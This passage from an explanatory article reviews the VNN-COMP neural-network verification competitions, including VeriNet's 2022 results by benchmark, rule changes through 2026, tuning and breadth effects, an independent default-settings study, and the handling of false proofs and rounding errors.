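In their ablation test on two residual networks, the constraints reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The number of proofs rose much less, because each case took longer to bound. On the harder network, adding the constraints raised the number of images proved robust from 42 to 47 out of 100, and the new splitting rules raised it to 55.

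### Counterexamples and proofs

VeriNet found 228 counterexamples on the scored benchmarks, and its two rivals found 227 each. On the large residual networks, VeriNet and MN-BaB each found three and alpha-beta-CROWN found none. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had proposed that benchmark and kept only images that withstood an attack from 20 random starting points, so these counterexamples were not easy to find.

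The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, proved 723 properties, while MN-BaB proved 585 and VeriNet proved 526. Nearly half of the 197-property gap between VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN came from one benchmark, nn4sys.

The organisers judged none of VeriNet's answers wrong. They counted 1 wrong answer from Marabou, 5 from Verapak and 41 from CGDTest, a testing tool from the University of Waterloo that came fifth.

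### Where the 382.5 points went

The table divides the gap between VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Networks | Proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN | Proofs by VeriNet | VeriNet's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvana UNet | Image segmentation | 39 | 3 | 6.4 | 93.6 |
| VGGNet16 | Large photograph classifier | 14 | 5 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| nn4sys | Database indexing and size estimates | 152 | 57 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
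| oval21 | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 17 | 64.9 | 35.1 |
| Large ResNets | Residual, 100 or 200 classes | 69 | 48 | 66.4 | 33.6 |
| SRI ResNet A | Residual, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 12 | 69.7 | 30.3 |
| SRI ResNet B | Residual, CIFAR-10 | 28 | 20 | 73.8 | 26.2 |
| mnistfc | Fully connected, MNIST | 66 | 53 | 84.8 | 15.2 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Two-level lattice networks | 11 | 11 | 83.3 | 8.6 |
| Reach Prob Density | Probability estimates | 22 | 22 | 93.2 | 5.6 |
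| Collins RUL CNN | Remaining life of aircraft parts | 15 | 16 | 81.2 | 3.0 |
| cifar_biasfield | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 69 | 69 | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| RL Benchmarks | Reinforcement learning | 193 | 193 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The first three rows make up 58% of the gap. In Carvana UNet, the network labels the pixels of a car photograph, and the property to verify is that about 90% of the labels stay correct when each pixel changes slightly. VeriNet's three proofs took 257, 264 and 272 seconds, close to the 300-second limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 2.3 seconds on one of the same instances.

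On VGGNet16, a network with 138 million parameters, VeriNet and MN-BaB each proved five properties, while nnenum proved 11 without a GPU. Every benchmark had the same weight, so VeriNet lost slightly more points for the nine proofs it lacked on VGGNet16 than for the 95 it lacked on nn4sys.

On nn4sys, VeriNet was fastest or tied for fastest on 43 of the 57 properties it proved, but it apparently couldn't handle the rest of the benchmark. A likely reason is that the 2022 version added networks with a more complicated structure, which estimate how many records a database query will return.

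On the reinforcement-learning networks, VeriNet solved the same instances as alpha-beta-CROWN and finished five points behind, 3,547 to 3,552. These networks are small, and six tools scored above 98% on them, so the result does little to distinguish the tools.

VeriNet's first place on the unscored cifar2020 set is more informative. It solved fewer instances than alpha-beta-CROWN, 126 to 129, but earned more points, 1,486 to 1,479, because it was fastest more often, on 109 instances against 78. The two tools were thus about equal on convolutional networks of moderate size, although Brix and colleagues caution that the set has few unsolved instances left and so is a poor measure of further improvement.

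### The bias-field benchmark

The VeriNet team proposed cifar_biasfield, which tests robustness to bias fields. These are smooth variations in brightness across an image, such as the darkening towards the corners of a photograph or the uneven intensity of an MRI scan. The usual robustness property instead lets every pixel change independently, which allows noise patterns that a camera or scanner would rarely produce.

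A bias field multiplies each pixel by a factor that depends on its position. Suppose the factor is a + b · u, where u is the distance from the left edge. A pixel with value 0.5 at u = 0.4 becomes 0.5a + 0.2b. Because the image is fixed, each new pixel value is a linear function of a and b, so an ordinary network layer can compute it. The benchmark uses 16 coefficients like a and b. For each image, the VeriNet team placed such a layer in front of a classifier with eight convolutional layers. The combined network has 16 inputs instead of the classifier's 3,072, and the property to verify is again that small input changes do not alter the label. Any verifier that supports the layers can therefore check it without new code.

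VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN each proved 69 properties and found one counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN scored 100% and VeriNet 98.0%, a difference due entirely to speed bonuses. MN-BaB proved only 36 and scored 54.9%. CGDTest scored 99.3%, between VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN, but it answered UNSAT on all 72 instances, and the organisers could prove only one of those answers wrong.

The group had prepared VeriNet for this kind of problem. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), by Henriksen, Lomuscio and two co-authors, introduced the encoding and an extended version of the tool, VeriNetBF, which added GPU support and input splitting. VeriNetBF could analyse networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs. In *Robust training of neural networks against bias field perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio also developed a way to train networks to withstand such distortions.

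### From 90% to 70% of the winner's score

VeriNet's overall score was 90% of alpha-beta-CROWN's in 2021 and 70% in 2022. Much of the drop came from the change in benchmarks. Only mnistfc, oval21 and nn4sys counted toward the score in both years, and nn4sys had new networks. ACAS Xu, VeriNet's best benchmark in 2021, no longer counted. Without Carvana UNet, VGGNet16 and nn4sys, VeriNet's 2022 score would have been 84% of alpha-beta-CROWN's.

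The new hardware and rules make the fall harder to interpret, but neither obviously caused it. VeriNet moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, which should have helped it if anything. Both tools received almost the same number of extra points for easy counterexamples, and adding the same amount to two totals brings their ratio closer to 100%.

The best benchmark for comparing the two years is mnistfc, because only its images changed. VeriNet solved 86% as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN in 2021 and 85% as many in 2022. Its benchmark score still fell by about eight points because it lost its speed advantage. It was fastest or tied for fastest on nearly every instance it solved in 2021, but on only 50 of 71 in 2022. On oval21, the two tools produced equal numbers of proofs in 2021, but alpha-beta-CROWN produced eight more than VeriNet in 2022, most likely because of the new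 cutting planes.

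## What the competition shows about benchmarking verifiers

### The editions after 2022

Alpha-beta-CROWN also won the next four competitions. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), reports seven entrants. That year the organisers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 to 150 points and dropped the speed bonus. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), reports eight entrants and describes a new vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks chosen by at least half of the entrants form the regular track. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into an extended track, which is ranked separately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks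 seven tools under much the same rules.

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck followed with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the organisers, built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

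The four participant lists include no tool from Imperial College and no reason for its absence. Elena Botoeva, who helped develop the first Venus and is now at the University of Kent, did return. She worked on NeVer2, which came sixth in 2024, and on Bright, which came seventh in 2026. Bright uses branch and bound on a GPU and can pass some cases to a MILP solver, much as Venus2 does.

### Breadth and the overall score

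A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so it gets nothing for a benchmark it skips. In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues acknowledge that this favours tools that support every benchmark. They consider it a useful incentive but suspect that it also deters new teams. In 2022, 18 tools registered but only 11 competed.

The competition's ranking favors tools that enter more benchmarks. Venus came seventh in 2021 with three benchmarks. In 2023, FastBATLLNN, a tool for a single type of network, solved all 32 instances of the only benchmark it entered and finished last. That year, nnenum averaged 74 points on six benchmarks and came fifth, while Marabou averaged 66 on nine and came second. Bright averaged 91 points on its 11 benchmarks in 2026, behind only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck. Average scores, however, favor tools that enter fewer benchmarks,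 because teams tend to enter the ones that suit their tools.

The vote on benchmarks slightly reduces the advantage of tools that support many of them. A benchmark that few tools support can go into the extended track, where skipping it doesn't affect the main ranking. But the entrants voted 24 of the 30 benchmarks into the regular track in 2026, so breadth still matters a lot. Small benchmarks also still count as much as large ones. On cersyve, a set of only 12 instances about control systems, each solved instance was worth 8.3 points.

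A separate problem was that the speed bonus depended on the start-up times that the organisers subtracted. Brix and colleagues call the measurement of these times flawed and noisy. Dropping the bonus removed this source of error from the scores. Under the new rule, VeriNet would have tied with alpha-beta-CROWN on cifar_biasfield but lost its first place on cifar2020.

The competition restarts every tool for each instance, whereas a user would normally check many properties of one network in a single run. Each instance also has its own time limit, so giving up early on a hopeless case leaves no extra time for the others. A batch mode would address both problems, but as of 2026 it was only an idea for future competitions.

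### Home-made benchmarks and tuning

Entrants propose many of the benchmarks. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. For three of the seven, the team removed the instances that plain CROWN, the method underlying its tool, could prove. This makes the benchmarks harder for everyone but ties their difficulty to one tool's method. Teams don't always win the benchmarks they propose, though. VeriNet won neither mnistfc nor cifar_biasfield, the two its team proposed.

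Teams can also tune their tools to each benchmark before the final run. The organisers limit this by drawing new random instances, which became mandatory in 2022, so teams can't prepare for particular images. But the networks stay the same, and Brix and colleagues note that teams choose settings for individual networks. Many of the best tools combine several strategies, each with its own settings. Such a tool may therefore perform much worse on a new network than it did in the competition. Brix and colleagues proposed randomising the networks as well, so that developers would have to automate the tuning. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still listed less tuning among their ideas for the future.

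A tool can do well without tuning. NeuralSAT, which its developers say runs on all benchmarks untuned, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

Konstantin Kaulen, another of the organisers, entered a minimal tool in 2026 to find out how much of the competition is easy. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with a standard gradient attack, then tries bound propagation, and stops if that fails, without ever splitting the problem into cases. On the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Most of the counterexamples are therefore easy to find, and since 2022 each has earned as many points as a proof.

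### An independent test with default settings

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, reports a study that assesses verifiers from the user's perspective. The study, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from the research literature. It tested local robustness on 100 images per network, first with ε = 0.012 and then with eight other values. Each run had a one-hour time limit. The CPU tools were limited to one processor core and 3 GB of memory, and the GPU tools had a graphics card. The study used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

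The eight tools included VeriNet but not Venus. The table shows how many instances each tool solved on ReLU networks without pooling layers at ε = 0.012. BaBSB and the newer BaDNB are both related to the OVAL tool that shared third place in 2021.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST (2,500) | CIFAR-10 (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
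| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

The ranking of the verifiers depends on the dataset. Alpha-beta-CROWN was best on MNIST, and BaDNB was best on CIFAR-10. Among the CPU tools, VeriNet came first on MNIST and second to Neurify on CIFAR-10.

König also measured how much each tool adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only that tool solves. This can be misleading when two tools are alike. If two tools solve the same 100 instances, both have a marginal contribution of zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a tool's contribution over every possible order of adding the tools, which gives each of the two tools 50. On MNIST, VeriNet had the highest Shapley value of the CPU tools, 618, but a marginal contribution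 of only 16. Neurify solved half as many instances as VeriNet but had a marginal contribution of 26.

König concludes that the verifiers complement one another and that no single algorithm represents the state of the art. The results support this, but the practical gain from combining the CPU tools on ReLU networks was modest. VeriNet alone solved 94% of the MNIST instances that any of the five could solve. Running VeriNet and nnenum for half an hour each would have solved 1,817 instances, only 18 more than VeriNet solved in an hour. On CIFAR-10, combining Neurify and VeriNet in the same way raised the total from 915 to 963.

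Some differences also come from software problems rather than the algorithms. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because it could not read the shape of their input, and most of the CPU tools' failures on CIFAR-10 were errors that either concerned the network's structure or had no clear cause.

VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN complemented each other more clearly on networks with curved activation functions. On MNIST networks with Sigmoid functions, VeriNet solved 581 of 600 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 306. With Tanh, VeriNet solved 556 and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 319. On the CIFAR-10 networks, VeriNet solved no instances with either function, while alpha-beta-CROWN solved 538 with Sigmoid and 497 with Tanh.

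A GPU costs more to rent, so König repeated the comparison with GPU time cut by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds per instance. This hardly affected alpha-beta-CROWN on the MNIST ReLU networks, where it still solved 2,245 instances.

The same analysis gave different results for the 2022 competition. Among the three GPU tools, alpha-beta-CROWN did dominate, since removing VeriNet or MN-BaB would not have reduced the number of instances solved. But when König included the CPU tools, Marabou, which had finished seventh, was the only tool to solve 36 of the instances on convolutional and residual networks, while alpha-beta-CROWN was the only one to solve 15. The overall ranking was a good guide to which tool to try first, but it did not show that Marabou was the one most worth trying second on these networks.

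König attributes the contrast between the two analyses mainly to the benchmarks, since the competition had only 17 networks for image robustness. Tuning is probably another cause, because developers who see the benchmarks in advance can fix the kind of errors that stopped their tools in König's study.

### Which VeriNet?

König's study also used a different version of VeriNet from the one that had finished third. Müller and colleagues write in the 2022 competition report that the competition version was not public, and they link to an older one. König ran VeriNet through DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into each verifier's own format, and acknowledges that the copy in DNNV lags behind the standalone tool. The study's figures may therefore understate what VeriNet could do in 2022, and they cannot confirm its competition result.

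Most of the 2026 entrants link to the exact version of the code they submitted. The alpha-beta-CROWN team also keeps a separate copy for reproducing its competition results. PyRAT is an exception because its source code is closed, though researchers can get a free licence.

Ladner and colleagues also published the platform that runs the competition. Anyone with a suitable server can install it and run a tool through the same steps. The organisers, who pay for the Amazon machines, published it mainly to save money on test runs, but it also makes independent checks easier. The platform would not have helped an outsider check VeriNet in 2022, because they would still have needed the tool.

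### Progress from year to year

A higher score than last year's does not show that a tool has improved, because the benchmarks and the rival tools change. Even the number of solved instances may not be comparable between years. In 2023, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 21 instances of cGAN, a benchmark on image generators. In 2026 it solved 20 of 21, but the organisers had replaced the benchmark with a new version.

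ACAS Xu allows a better comparison, since its 186 instances and 116-second time limit were the same in both years. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, solved 95 instances in 2023 and 177 in 2026. But like cifar2020, ACAS Xu can no longer measure progress among the leading tools, since one had already solved every instance in 2023 and three did so in 2026. Brix and colleagues suggested carrying over one especially hard benchmark each year as a scored measure of progress. The 2026 organisers reused many old benchmarks, but they still describe a benchmark designed to measure progress as a future idea.

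Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University have instead found a way to make old benchmarks harder. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose sign is undecided. The small network from the first section illustrates the idea. Its output always equals x, which needs no ReLUs, but writing x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives the verifier two undecided ReLUs. The 2026 Relusplitter benchmark has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, from ACAS Xu, oval21 and the Imperial group's two benchmarks, mnistfc and cifar_biasfield.

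A second new benchmark is more loosely linked to the group. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, a method for making networks provably robust, which comes from a 2024 paper Lomuscio co-authored. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks for up to 1,000 seconds each and chose 60 that covered a range of difficulty, including 18 that it had failed to settle. In the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck 33, so the benchmark can still measure improvement.

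### False proofs

The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. On the cGAN benchmark in 2026, SobolBox gave 19 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, which left it with −110 points and a score of zero. The penalty strongly deters guessing, but it is the same for a corrupted counterexample, which is easy to detect, as for a false proof, which could lead someone to trust an unsafe network. Agate, a newcomer, proved 254 properties correctly but finished with an overall score of zero, because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out and the organisers counted 955 wrong answers.

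The organisers can penalise a false proof only if someone finds a valid counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proving all 200 properties in a benchmark of vision transformers, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 79. The alpha-beta-CROWN team later discovered that Marabou's method was unsound on these networks, because the Gurobi solver could report that no counterexample existed when one did. Nobody noticed during the competition, since the benchmark left out images for which an attack had found a counterexample. Marabou kept its 100 points in the published ranking, where it would otherwise have finished fourth instead of second.

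A verifier can also earn points for correct answers it hasn't proved. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs and answers UNSAT if it finds none that violate the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound because the search may miss the worst input. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox got full points for 115 such answers, all of them correct.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 regular track test soundness directly. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a tool that answers UNSAT just because its search found nothing may be caught giving a wrong answer. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

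Misread problem files are another source of wrong answers. VNN-LIB 1.0, the format for properties, had no precise grammar or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser. In 2023, NeuralSAT lost 5,250 points for 35 wrong answers, all caused by parsing constraints incorrectly. RPM lost its mnistfc answers in 2021 to the same kind of bug. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. It can also express properties that the old format could not, such as a comparison between two networks. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track was available in the new format, but tools could still use the old one.

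### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers, which can make a proof wrong even if the method is sound in exact arithmetic. Suppose a verifier is checking whether y is always at most 1.2, and the true maximum of y is 1.20000001. Both numbers round to the same value in single precision, which many GPU programs use for speed, so the verifier could declare the property proved. Brix and colleagues wrote that few or none of the tools in the first three competitions were safe against such errors. PyRAT's developers claim this safety only for runs on a CPU, and in 2026 PyRAT competed on a machine with a GPU.

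Counterexamples have the same problem, and the earlier rules made it worse by letting a counterexample violate the stated constraints within a small tolerance. In the small network, y equals x and x is at most 1, so the property that y is at most 1 holds. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 would count as a valid counterexample. If one tool proved the property and another refuted it this way, the organisers would have to accept both answers.

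In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran each submitted input through the network with fixed versions of the software and checked the output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had answered UNSAT received the penalty. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample went into a separate class. It still earned full points, because the tool may have rounded differently, but tools that had answered UNSAT were not penalised for it.

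Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but no longer because a tool has enlarged the set of allowed inputs. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so different software could assign a counterexample very close to the boundary to a different class. Ladner and colleagues accept this as a compromise that makes the competition's verdicts repeatable but still dependent on the software.
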